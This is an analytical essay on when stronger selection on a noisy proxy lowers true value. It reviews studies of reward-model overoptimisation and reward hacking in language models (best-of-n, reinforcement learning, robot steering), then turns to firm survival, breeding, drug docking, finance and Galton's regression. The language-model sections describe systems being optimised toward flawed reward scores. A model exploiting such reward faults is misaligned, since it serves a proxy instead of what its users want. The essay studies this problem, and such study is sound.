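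The gold score rose and later fell, both under best-of-n and under reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to write higher-scoring answers. To compare the two, Gao and colleagues measured selection strength by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the language model's original output. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

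KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted two formulas for the gold score, measured from the baseline:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. A larger β makes the curve turn down sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up when they tested it with up to 60,000. This 60-fold increase in answers raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

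In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the baseline at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with the number of answers n, a curve that peaks at n = 100 would return to the baseline only at about n = 5 million. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the baseline at about 2.7 times that distance.

Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so more selection was possible before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

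Since independent Gaussian noise can't make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or, more likely in their view, something besides noise caused the fall. In their interpretation, regressional Goodhart explains why the gold score climbs more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and extremal Goodhart explains most of the later fall. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answer.

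The experiment's design gives this interpretation some support. The gold model always preferred the answer with the higher gold score, so its labels contained no random mistakes, and the proxies' errors therefore came from what they had failed to learn. The fitted best-of-n formula also eventually falls below the baseline, which independent noise can't cause, whatever its distribution. This second point is weaker because it relies on extending the formula beyond the data.

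### Why reinforcement learning is a weaker test of noise

Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the pool of answers keeps changing. After enough steps, the model may write answers that the original would not have produced in any feasible number of draws. If true value then falls, these new answers may be the cause, so the fall doesn't show that selection from the original pool would have lowered true value.

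Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning also tends to average out isolated scoring errors and amplify those that follow a pattern. If a reward model happens to overrate one odd answer, best-of-n can select that answer, but the error has little effect on reinforcement learning unless similar answers also score too high. A fall under reinforcement learning is therefore good evidence of a systematic fault in the reward model, but poor evidence about noise.

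Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimisation. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The resemblance suggests that the same faults in the proxies caused both curves. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

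### A theorem about a single peak

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a theorem meant to guarantee that the curve has at most one peak for best-of-n and some related methods, which matters to anyone who wants to stop at the peak. It states that if true reward is bounded and never negative, its expected value either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but it allows a curve that rises forever, so it doesn't show that a fall is inevitable.

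The theorem is also too broad as stated. In the hiring test where one applicant in ten had seen the questions, true value was always 0 or 1, yet the curve rose, fell and rose again. The proof applies a classical result about the average of a fixed function under shifting weights, but the function in the proof changes with n. A single peak does follow if the calibration curve has a single peak, because the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than the calibration curve. Researchers have to measure whether a real reward model meets that condition.

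In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and deliberately reversed the relation between proxy and true reward among the top scorers. The resulting fall in true reward demonstrates the mechanism but is not evidence about real reward models. In a more realistic experiment, they trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of them wrong, and applied the proxies to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. True reward rose and then fell in some runs. In others, the proxy conflicted with true reward from the start, so any selection lowered true reward.

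### How often the curve fell in 65 pairings

Most of these experiments were designed to produce a fall, so they can't show how common falls are. Gui and colleagues provide the most systematic count. They used a public collection of answers from four language models, with 32 answers per prompt, each scored by 13 reward models. The prompts covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, exam questions from many subjects, Python programming and instructions that a program can check. Pairing each reward model with each of the five tasks gave 65 curves.

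In 59 of the 65 pairings, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was at least as accurate as the average answer to the same prompt. In the other six, all in programming, it was less accurate. Only one of these six, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, met their strict definition of a rise followed by a fall. Accuracy peaked at two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three other reward models, accuracy was already lower at two answers than at one. Between one answer and 32, it fell by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

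Independent noise can't explain results like these, since even with heavy tails it leaves the top scorers at least as accurate on average as the whole set. Sampling error could produce a small deficit, but in four of the six pairings, a limit on n that Gui and colleagues chose using half of the prompts gave a statistically supported gain on the other half. These reward models systematically overrated some kinds of wrong program.

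Gui and colleagues examined the wrong programs with high scores but did not identify a feature that explained their scores. The risk also depended on which language model had written the programs, so it was not a fixed property of the reward model.

Limiting n raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad pairings, but by less than one point across all 65. The collection dates from 2024, so the number of bad pairings may be different with newer reward models.

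### A failure in mathematics that depended on the input format

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 grade-school problems in GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question attached and once without it. With the question attached, no curve had a statistically supported fall. Without it, the one clear failure came when the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was about 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

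The obvious explanation is that a reward model can't score an answer accurately without the question. To test this, Gui and colleagues gave Tulu the same answers in two more formats. One kept the usual conversation layout but replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, and the other attached a question from a different problem.

| Input to the reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of the top 1% compared with average | Peak n | Drop by n = 256 |
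|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points |

Only the drop in the second row is larger than chance could easily produce. With the placeholder, Tulu had no more information about the question than in the answer-only format, yet the clear fall disappeared, so the missing question can't have been the whole cause. The answer-only format also changed the layout of the conversation, and Tulu may have scored badly because the input no longer looked like its training text.

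The curve changed with the format, even though the answers, their correctness and the reward model were the same in every row. In the answer-only format, the top 1% of answers were less accurate than the average answer, which independent noise would not produce. This looks like a systematic fault in the reward model, caused by unfamiliar input.

### Pools of ten thousand answers

The pools in these two experiments are too small to show what happens with thousands of candidates. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a problem, mostly in mathematics and programming. They scored the answers with six reward models and compared the scores of right and wrong ones.

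In all 18 tabulated combinations of reward model, language model and problem set, right answers had a higher average score than wrong answers. Wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of them. Both conditions held for about 71% of single problems. If the scores were Gaussian, these conditions would produce a curve that rises and eventually falls toward zero, which might suggest that most problems should show a fall.

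Yet overall accuracy kept rising. The table gives results for four of the reward models, first for all problems and then for the cases where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking.

| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 512 | All, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 512 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
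| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 17.4% | 5.7% |

The Gaussian conditions predict too many falls partly because the crossover, where wrong answers start to win, can occur at a very large number of answers. With the tabulated averages for GSM8K, the crossover formula gives about 20 answers for a reward model called RAMO and more than a billion for Skywork-Llama-8B. The shape of the distributions also matters. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side with every reward model, so some of their extra variance came from answers with very low scores, which never win. Gaussian curves were also often a poor fit. For Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B on one set of mathematics problems, they passed a test of fit for 45% of the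 right-answer distributions and 23% of the wrong-answer distributions.

The steep falls in the last three columns need careful reading, because Yano and colleagues chose those cases because accuracy fell. A selector who draws 8,192 times from a pool of 10,000 answers will get the pool's top-scoring answer more than half the time, so accuracy on a single problem depends heavily on whether that answer is right. Even with harmless Gaussian noise, the top answer would be wrong for some problems, and a researcher who collected those problems would see a fall. A fresh set of 10,000 answers to the same problems would show how much of the fall was real.

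Yano and colleagues also tested a rule that stops sampling when Gaussian curves fitted to the scores predict a fall. With a budget of 8,192 answers, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the compute. It raised overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points for the last reward model in the table and changed it by less than 0.1 points for the other three. If most of the predicted falls had been real and near the stopping point, stopping early should have improved accuracy more.

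### Falls on GSM8K and in robot control

Two other papers from 2026 report larger falls, though both used conditions in which falls were likely. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them mainly with OASST, an older reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Unless a single random answer to a BigBench-Hard question is right less than 1.7% of the time, that curve ended below its baseline, which would again rule out independent noise.

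Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported fall on GSM8K with up to 256 answers. Both papers use the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B, whose curve rises and falls in Yu's plot. The difference may come from the language model that wrote the answers, the larger number of answers, or Gui's stricter statistical test. A fall found for one reward model on one set of problems may not occur with answers from another source.

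Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model had learned to judge. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they lowered each answer's reward score in proportion to the network's error. This penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers from 71.5% to 81.1%. The improvement fits their explanation, because penalizing unusual answers would help little if the reward model's errors were spread at random over all answers.

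This doesn't settle the matter, because choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward score also beat the reward model on all three sets of problems, and was the best of the three methods on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. Being ordinary seems to be a sign of correctness in its own right. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from adding a second, better proxy, regardless of what was wrong with the first.

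*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu et al., 2026) applied best-of-n to a simulated robot arm. A frozen model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a second simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to the second simulator. In one condition they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, and in two others they made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

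Performance on some tasks fell with more candidates. When the robot had to hand over a soda can and the scorer's positions were noisy, it succeeded in five of ten attempts with 5 candidates and one of ten with 75. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, the rate of safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75 when the simulated arm responded too strongly. But Khattar and colleagues selected these examples because they showed the effect, and there were few attempts. Across all 60 cases and all three kinds of error, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. With a perfect scorer, it would have risen to 49.8%.

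A better-controlled result comes from decisions for which they had saved all 75 candidates. They kept only the movements that the noisy scorer predicted to be safe, then chose the one with the most predicted progress. The chosen movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when they selected from 5 candidates, and in 161 when they selected from all 75. Because the pool was fixed, selection alone caused the increase.

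Gaussian error in a score never makes the curve fall if it is independent of true value. The Gaussian noise here, however, was in the positions of objects, which the scorer turned into a score using contacts, grasps and safety limits. An error of a few centimetres can change a predicted collision into a predicted near miss but make no difference to a movement in open space. The resulting error in the score is neither Gaussian nor independent of how good the movement is, so noise in the scorer's input can act like a systematic fault in the score.

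The robot experiments are also further from pure passive selection than the others, because selection repeats after every five steps and each choice changes the situation in which the model proposes its next movements.

### The tails of real reward models

If heavy-tailed noise caused these falls, real reward models should show signs of heavy tails. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open models, a small OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat model's text were roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify but consistent with light tails.

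Random draws reveal little about very rare scores, so they also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. The chat model was so unlikely to write that string that selecting among its own answers would be a far easier way to gain reward.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, and Kwa and colleagues expected the errors to depend on true value. Later results seem to support that expectation. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on programming, and some made results worse as soon as there was a second answer to choose from. One of these was Starling-7B, apparently the same model Kwa and colleagues tested. Its tails may be different for programs than for chat, but even heavy tails would only bring the curve back to the baseline, so they would not explain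 a fall below it.

Gui and colleagues also tested whether the spread of the highest scores could predict which pairings would benefit from a limit on n. Random guessing would rank a randomly chosen pairing that benefits above one that doesn't 50% of the time. The spread did so 36% of the time, compared with 97% for the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and 98% for the accuracy of its top-scoring answers. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether a curve will fall, and needs to check whether the top-scoring answers are right.

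The evidence from frozen models points mostly to systematic faults. In the clearest failures, wrong answers took more of the top scores than they could have if scoring errors were unrelated to correctness. Heavy-tailed noise could still contribute to milder falls that stay above the baseline, and nobody has ruled it out for reward models in general. Falls seem to be uncommon. The one broad count found a strict rise and fall in 1 of 65 pairings and harm from the start in 3 more, all within 32 answers. A fall can begin almost immediately, as with the peaks at two and four answers, or only after hundreds.

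### Beyond the size of the pool

These counts describe only the range the researchers tested. With n candidates, the result depends mainly on the top 1/n of the score distribution, so a fault that affects only rarer answers barely changes the result. Gui and colleagues show that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of the distribution, their expected accuracies with n candidates differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

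Suppose a reward model is reliable except in the top 0.1% of its scores, where every answer is wrong. This fault can lower accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points with 32 candidates, which a study of ordinary size could miss, but by up to 63 points with 1,000. The 59 pairings without a bad top eighth may therefore include some that would fail at larger n, so Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extend a rising curve beyond the pool.

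The same caution applies to a falling curve. In one group of the robot tasks, safe completion dropped from 34% with 30 candidates to 14% with 50, then partly recovered with 75. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results up to 60,000, but they could confirm this only by drawing the 60,000 answers.

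## Selection on noisy scores in business, breeding, drug discovery and finance

Domains differ in how often they measure a candidate, and this can determine whether the curve falls. A reward model scores each answer once, while a market tests a firm every year it stays open. This difference counts against premise 5 of the argument for universality, which holds that nothing in the argument depends on the domain.

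### Fifty simulated firms

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm had a skill of either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and its performance was its skill plus luck. In every period, the five worst performers closed and new firms took their places, each with an even chance of being skilled. They ran each version 10,000 times for 100 periods. Selection strength here is the number of periods.

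In the first version, each firm drew its luck on entry and kept it for life. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck was Gaussian, but when luck was Cauchy it rose at first and then fell back close to one half, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. In the second version, every firm drew new luck each period, and the skilled share rose throughout with both kinds of luck.

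The two versions differ because each round is a new test when luck changes, whereas a firm with lasting luck gets the same score every time. Repeated cuts on an unchanging score amount to one harsher cut. Nine rounds that each remove a tenth of the firms leave the top 39% of the original group, and fifty leave the top 0.5%.

The same assumptions, applied to one very large group of firms without newcomers, give the following shares of skilled firms among the survivors.

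| Rounds survived | Lasting Gaussian luck | Lasting Laplace luck | Lasting Cauchy luck | Cauchy luck redrawn each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 22 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

When each firm's luck is redrawn from a Cauchy distribution every round, selection sorts the firms by skill more slowly at first than when luck is lasting. Each round removes only the bottom tenth, which includes many skilled firms that have had a terrible year. But evidence of skill accumulates over the rounds, and by the 22nd round the survivors are more skilled than the survivors under lasting luck.

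Denrell and colleagues prove that when luck is redrawn each round, the share of skilled firms rises in every round, for any continuous distribution of luck. An unskilled firm fails when its luck is below the survival threshold c, while a skilled firm fails only when its luck is below c − 1. Both draw their luck from the same distribution, so the skilled firm is less likely to fail.

With lasting luck, whether the skilled share rises or falls depends on the *hazard* of the luck distribution, which is its density at a point divided by the probability of exceeding that point. The hazard measures how concentrated the remaining firms are just above the bar. When each round removes only a few firms, unskilled survivors fail at a rate proportional to the hazard at c, and skilled survivors at a rate proportional to the hazard at c − 1. If the hazard is always increasing, as with Gaussian luck, unskilled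 survivors fail faster and the skilled share keeps rising. If the hazard eventually decreases, the skilled share eventually falls.

Under Cauchy luck, skilled and unskilled survivors have the same failure rate when the bar is at 1. With the bar at 3, a skilled survivor is about 39% more likely than an unskilled one to fail next. The unskilled firms needed more luck to survive, and very large Cauchy draws are so spread out that few of these firms are just above the bar. Skill helped the other firms survive earlier cuts, so more of them remain just above the bar.

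### When new measurements help

Luck that fades over time can also cause a decline. In another simulation, a firm's performance each period was a fraction b of its previous performance plus a new Cauchy draw, and 35% of the firms were replaced each period. The skilled share rose and then fell when b was 0.9, but levelled off when b was 0.8.

The bar for survival must also keep rising, because the skilled share never falls if every firm above a fixed cutoff survives. The decline usually happens even when newcomers imitate survivors. It still occurred when newcomers had a 90% chance of copying a survivor's skill level, and disappeared only when they always copied it.

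Fresh measurements remove the decline in this model because a firm has to pass each one separately. Adding the results together may not remove it. The average of any number of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, so an employer who gives ten tests with such errors and hires the applicant with the highest average gains nothing over giving one test. One enormous error can dominate the average, but it can get an applicant through only one of ten tests that must be passed separately. Denrell and colleagues found that when luck accumulated from period to period, the skilled share again rose and then fell if selection was strong enough.

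If each round draws new luck from a Cauchy distribution, adding a round always raises the share of skilled firms among those kept, but making a single round stricter can lower it. In one round, keeping the top 37.5% of firms gives a skilled share of two thirds, while keeping the top 1% gives about 51%.

### Does this happen to real firms?

The decline in these industries is a model result rather than an observation. Denrell and colleagues suggest that it could occur where early popularity has lasting effects, as when customers choose a product because others already use it. They also cite Sorensen and Stuart (2000), who found that older firms patented at a higher rate but that other firms eventually cited their new patents less. This pattern would fit a population of survivors with lasting luck and declining skill. It would also fit the usual explanation, that older firms' knowledge has become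 outdated.

Another of their applications seems doubtful. They note that firms' growth rates roughly follow a Laplace distribution and are only weakly correlated from one period to the next. They infer from the Laplace shape that selection on growth would raise the share of productive firms only to a plateau. But the plateau requires firms' luck to persist across periods. If luck in growth is mostly new each period, as the weak correlation suggests, their theorem implies that the share should keep rising.

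In the model, average performance rises even while average skill falls. An investor who wants the income from a dominant product may therefore be right to choose the oldest surviving firm, since it still earns money from its early luck. That luck is part of the true value for the investor, but it is an error for a rival who wants to copy the firm's methods and can't copy the luck along with them.

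### Top performers and early luck

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, get a related result without eliminating anyone. The Independent's *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist* describes their simulation as a game of 50 rounds with five million players, who differ in skill and in how strongly past success improves their later chances. The highest scores tend to come from players whose later chances depend strongly on past success, and their early luck matters most.

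An extreme version makes this easy to calculate. Suppose half the players are skilled and have a 60% chance of winning a round, while the rest have a 40% chance. For half of each group, the rounds are independent. For the other half, the result of the first round repeats in all 50 rounds.

A perfect score of 50 almost certainly comes from a player whose first win was repeated, so it is no more informative than one win, and the player has a 60% chance of being skilled. A player with 35 wins must have played independent rounds and has a 99.97% chance of being skilled. The probability that the top scorer is skilled is 50% with one player, about 66% with four and 62% with ten, and it approaches 60% as more players join. The curve rises and then falls because some scores are reliable and others are not, and the most extreme scores are unreliable.

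*A normative theory of luck* contrasts this model with two earlier ones by the organisation theorist James March. In March's models, extreme success is also a weak indicator of merit, but expected merit probably levels off among the most successful instead of falling.

Music charts offer some observed evidence. Chengwei Liu, who co-wrote the 2012 study, analysed 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 from 1980 to 2008. Acts whose song peaked between 22nd and 30th place had the best predicted position for their next single. For acts with a top-20 hit, the predicted position was only about 40th to 45th. If true value is an act's expected success with its next song, this is an observed fall at the top of the calibration curve. The fall doesn't establish that luck was the cause, since a novelty song may leave an act with an audience that doesn't want another one.

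In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) examine the order of successes and failures. In one version of their model, high-quality people have a 60% chance of succeeding at first and low-quality people a 40% chance. These chances become 70% and 59.5% after a success, and 50% and 5% after a failure. Someone who succeeds twice has a 64% chance of being high-quality, compared with 87% for someone who fails and then succeeds. An observer who saw only the number of successes would put this chance at 26% for none, 66% for one and 64% for two, so it falls slightly between one success and two.

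They report two sets of data that fit this account. One comes from Music Lab, an online experiment in which people could download unfamiliar songs. Among songs with the same final market share, those that started out unpopular were of higher quality than those that started out popular. The other covers Canadian ice hockey players who reached the National Hockey League. Those the country's junior league did not initially select scored more points and earned higher salaries than those it did. Both comparisons support the idea that early success inflates later results. Neither measures how average quality changes as selection gets stronger, so neither shows a rise-and-fall curve.

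### Gains from selective breeding

Breeders choose parents by a noisy score, since an animal's size or yield depends on its circumstances as well as its genes. The standard prediction is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

R is the average of the offspring minus the average of the parents' generation. S is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on predictably. The equation has the same form as the Gaussian calibration line, with h² in place of k.

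For example, suppose body weight in a flock has a heritability of 0.3 and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 grams.

| Parents kept | Parents' advantage | Expected gain in offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Best half | 80 g | 24 g |
| Best tenth | 175 g | 53 g |
| Best hundredth | 267 g | 80 g |

Most of the parents' advantage disappears in the next generation, which is regression toward the mean in its original biological setting. Stricter selection still gives a larger gain each time. Where the equation's assumptions hold, then, noise does not have to make true value fall.

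The main assumption is that the relation between a parent's score and its genetic value is linear. This follows if both genetic value and luck are Gaussian, but it could fail at extreme scores if a few animals owed their size to very unusual circumstances. Even then, the offspring would grow up in their own circumstances, so the next generation is in effect a new measurement that removes much of the luck and keeps the inherited part.

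Selection has produced sustained gains, for instance in the quail that Muir and colleagues housed with half-siblings. The failures described earlier among hens and quail came from harm to cage mates, not from random error in the measured trait. The equation also doesn't account for the loss of genetic variation under very strict selection. Breeding from only a few parents uses up that variation faster, so later generations have less to gain.

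### False hits in very large drug libraries

Drug discovery comes closer to the predicted failure. Chemists often begin with a protein involved in a disease and look for small molecules that bind to it. A method called docking fits a computer model of each molecule into the protein's binding site and scores the fit. The score is the proxy, and whether the molecule binds is the true value. The number of molecules available to search has grown from about 3.5 million in stock in 2016 to more than 29 billion that suppliers can make on demand. Laboratories can usually test only dozens or hundreds of them.

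In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) docked between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors. They drew random subsets of different sizes and examined the 5,000 best scores in each. These scores improved steadily with each tenfold increase in subset size, without levelling off.

The very best scores improved even faster, because flaws in the scoring method inflated the scores of many of these molecules. Some were in strained shapes that a real molecule would be unlikely to adopt, and others had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Among the 1.3 billion molecules scored against the sigma-2 receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 had misplaced hydrogen atoms. Beyond the top 100,000, such artefacts almost disappeared.

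Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact, and artefacts outrank everything else. A library of a million molecules contains 10 artefacts, which take 10 of the top 100 places, while a library of a billion contains 10,000, which take all 100. A laboratory that tests only the top 100 from the larger library would find no molecules that bind, even though that library contains many more of them.

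They also simulated the problem with statistical distributions of artefacts and ordinary molecules, and artefacts again filled the top ranks as the library grew. One remedy was to choose 20 molecules from each of five ranges of rank, from the top 100 down to the top million. In large libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Another option is to rescore the leading molecules with a second method that has different flaws.

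Researchers observed the artefacts but only modelled the collapse in the number of successful tests. In laboratory tests, larger libraries have so far done better. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two searches for molecules that block beta-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics. One search covered 99 million molecules and tested 44, and the other covered 1.7 billion and tested 1,521. The larger search had twice the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that worked), and its hits were more potent.

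The doubling is uncertain because only five of the 44 molecules in the smaller search worked, which is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 5% to 24%. The larger search provides stronger evidence, because hit rates and potency improved steadily with the docking score across its 1,521 molecules.

*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* similarly compares libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules. The larger library gave more potent molecules and a higher hit rate among the top-scoring molecules, although the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller one.

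These results are compatible with the artefacts because researchers don't simply test the molecules with the highest raw scores. They can correct known flaws in the scoring and choose from a wide range of ranks. The top 100 of 1.3 billion molecules also make up a tiny part of the curve, about one molecule in 13 million. Tests on the D4 dopamine and sigma-2 receptors found that the hit rate rises with the docking score and then reaches a plateau. A calibration curve could follow this pattern over nearly all its range and still drop sharply at the end.

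The evidence doesn't settle whether the artefacts behave like independent noise. Selecting artefacts would return the hit rate to the baseline if binding and non-binding molecules are equally likely to be artefacts, and would push it below the baseline if artefacts are less likely to bind. But a molecule chosen at random almost never binds to a given protein, so the baseline is already close to zero and the two outcomes would look the same in the laboratory.

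### Backtests and bold forecasts

In finance, heavy-tailed luck is more likely to cause a decline when traders are selected on a single year's results than on a long record. Denrell and colleagues note that skill explains only a small part of the variation in trading results, and that stock returns fit a Student-t distribution. A trader with no skill can therefore have a spectacular year. But the trader usually needs new luck the next year, so a long record of separate years is much more informative than one extreme result.

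A backtest lacks this protection. It applies a trading rule to past prices to see how much the rule would have earned, and a computer can try thousands of rules on the same history. Repeating the test does not remove the effect of luck from a rule's score, because the price history is the same each time.

Analysts often judge trading rules by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of returns. If no rule has any real advantage and each backtest covers five years, the error in an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the errors are also Gaussian and independent, the best of 10 rules will have a backtested ratio of about 0.7 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 1.45. The expected future ratio is zero in both cases, before trading costs. Testing more rules therefore increases the overestimate, known as the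 optimizer's curse, but doesn't lower the expected future ratio.

If some rules really are better than others, trying more of them helps. Suppose the true ratios are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The winner's expected true ratio is then about 0.13 with 10 rules and 0.26 with 1,000. In both cases, its expected backtested ratio is about six times as high.

Dependence between past and future returns can reverse this. Suppose prices that have risen by chance tend to fall back, so that each point of luck in the backtest lowers the later ratio by 0.3. The winner's expected future ratio is then about −0.06 with 10 rules and −0.13 with 1,000. In this example, any reversal larger than 0.2 would make the ratio negative. The decline begins with the second rule because the relationship is still a straight line. All three calculations use assumed returns.

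Bold forecasts differ because their error depends on the forecaster's ability. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose careful and reckless forecasters are equally common and both make forecasts centred on zero, but with standard deviations of 1 and 3. If the outcome is 4, a forecaster who predicted almost exactly 4 is about 400 times as likely to be reckless as careful. An employer who hires forecasters for their most spectacular success would mostly hire reckless ones. Scoring all of each person's forecasts, including those about ordinary years, would help the employer identify the reckless forecasters.

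## Whether a statistical fact can explain anything

Premise 6 of the argument for universality is that one mathematical structure underlies every rise-and-fall curve. This is interesting only if the structure explains the curves, and philosophers of science disagree about whether such statistical facts explain anything. When a firm's top scorers do worse in the job than their scores suggested, statisticians often say this is just regression toward the mean. *Scientific Misunderstanding* quotes a complaint by Clarke and colleagues that this answer, without further detail, amounts to saying that scores changed because they changed.

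The commentary is a reply to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, which describes regression as occurring wherever two paired measures are imperfectly correlated, and warns scientists against inventing causes for it. The commentary objects that the predicted change depends on the group in which one places a person. If scores regress halfway toward the group's average, the prediction for the same applicant with a score of 80 is about 75 in a group that averages 70, but about 85 in a group that averages 90.

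### Galton's tall fathers

The dispute goes back to Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who found that very tall fathers tend to have sons who are taller than average but shorter than their fathers. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* illustrates this with parents and children who both average 68.2 inches. The standard deviation is 2 inches for parents and 2.8 inches for children, and the correlation between their heights is 0.5. The slope of the prediction line is therefore 0.5 × 2.8/2 = 0.7, so the children of parents who are 2 inches above average are expected to be 1.4 inches above average.

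Galton first looked for a cause that kept the spread of heights about the same in every generation. If children vary around their parents' heights, the spread should grow each time. Krashniak and Lamm (2017), in *Was regression to the mean really the solution to Darwin's problem with heredity?*, describe how he modelled the problem with a board of pins that scattered falling balls into a bell curve. In 1877 he proposed "inclined chutes" that pushed the balls back toward the centre before the next round of scattering. The chutes stood for some process in heredity that he had not yet found.

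Galton then found the same pattern where no such process could have caused it. The parents of unusually tall children were closer to the average than their children, and so were the brothers of unusually tall men. In the example above, a child who is 2 inches above average has a parent who is only about 0.7 inches above. Children's heights don't cause their parents' heights, and nobody inherits height from a brother. He concluded that the pattern was statistical, not biological.

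In *The Taming of Chance* (1990), the philosopher Ian Hacking called Galton's account of regression an early example of an autonomous statistical explanation. Ariew, in *Statistically autonomous explanations*, notes that Hacking meant "autonomous" as the opposite of "causal". Galton derived regression from the mathematics of the normal curve without saying what makes people tall. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet had earlier interpreted the same bell curves causally. He took the average to reflect causes that everyone shares and the spread to reflect accidental ones.

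### Explanations that leave out causes

Ariew, Rice and Rohwer (2015) defend Hacking's view in *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*. On their account, a scientist explains a pattern by assuming that a population roughly fits an idealised distribution, then deducing the pattern from the mathematics of that distribution.

They compare this with explaining the pressure of a gas after it expands at a constant temperature. A physicist could in principle trace the path of every molecule, about 6 × 10²³ of them in one mole. But even a complete record of those paths would leave out the important fact that almost any other set of paths would have produced the same pressure. A derivation from the distribution of molecular speeds includes this fact.

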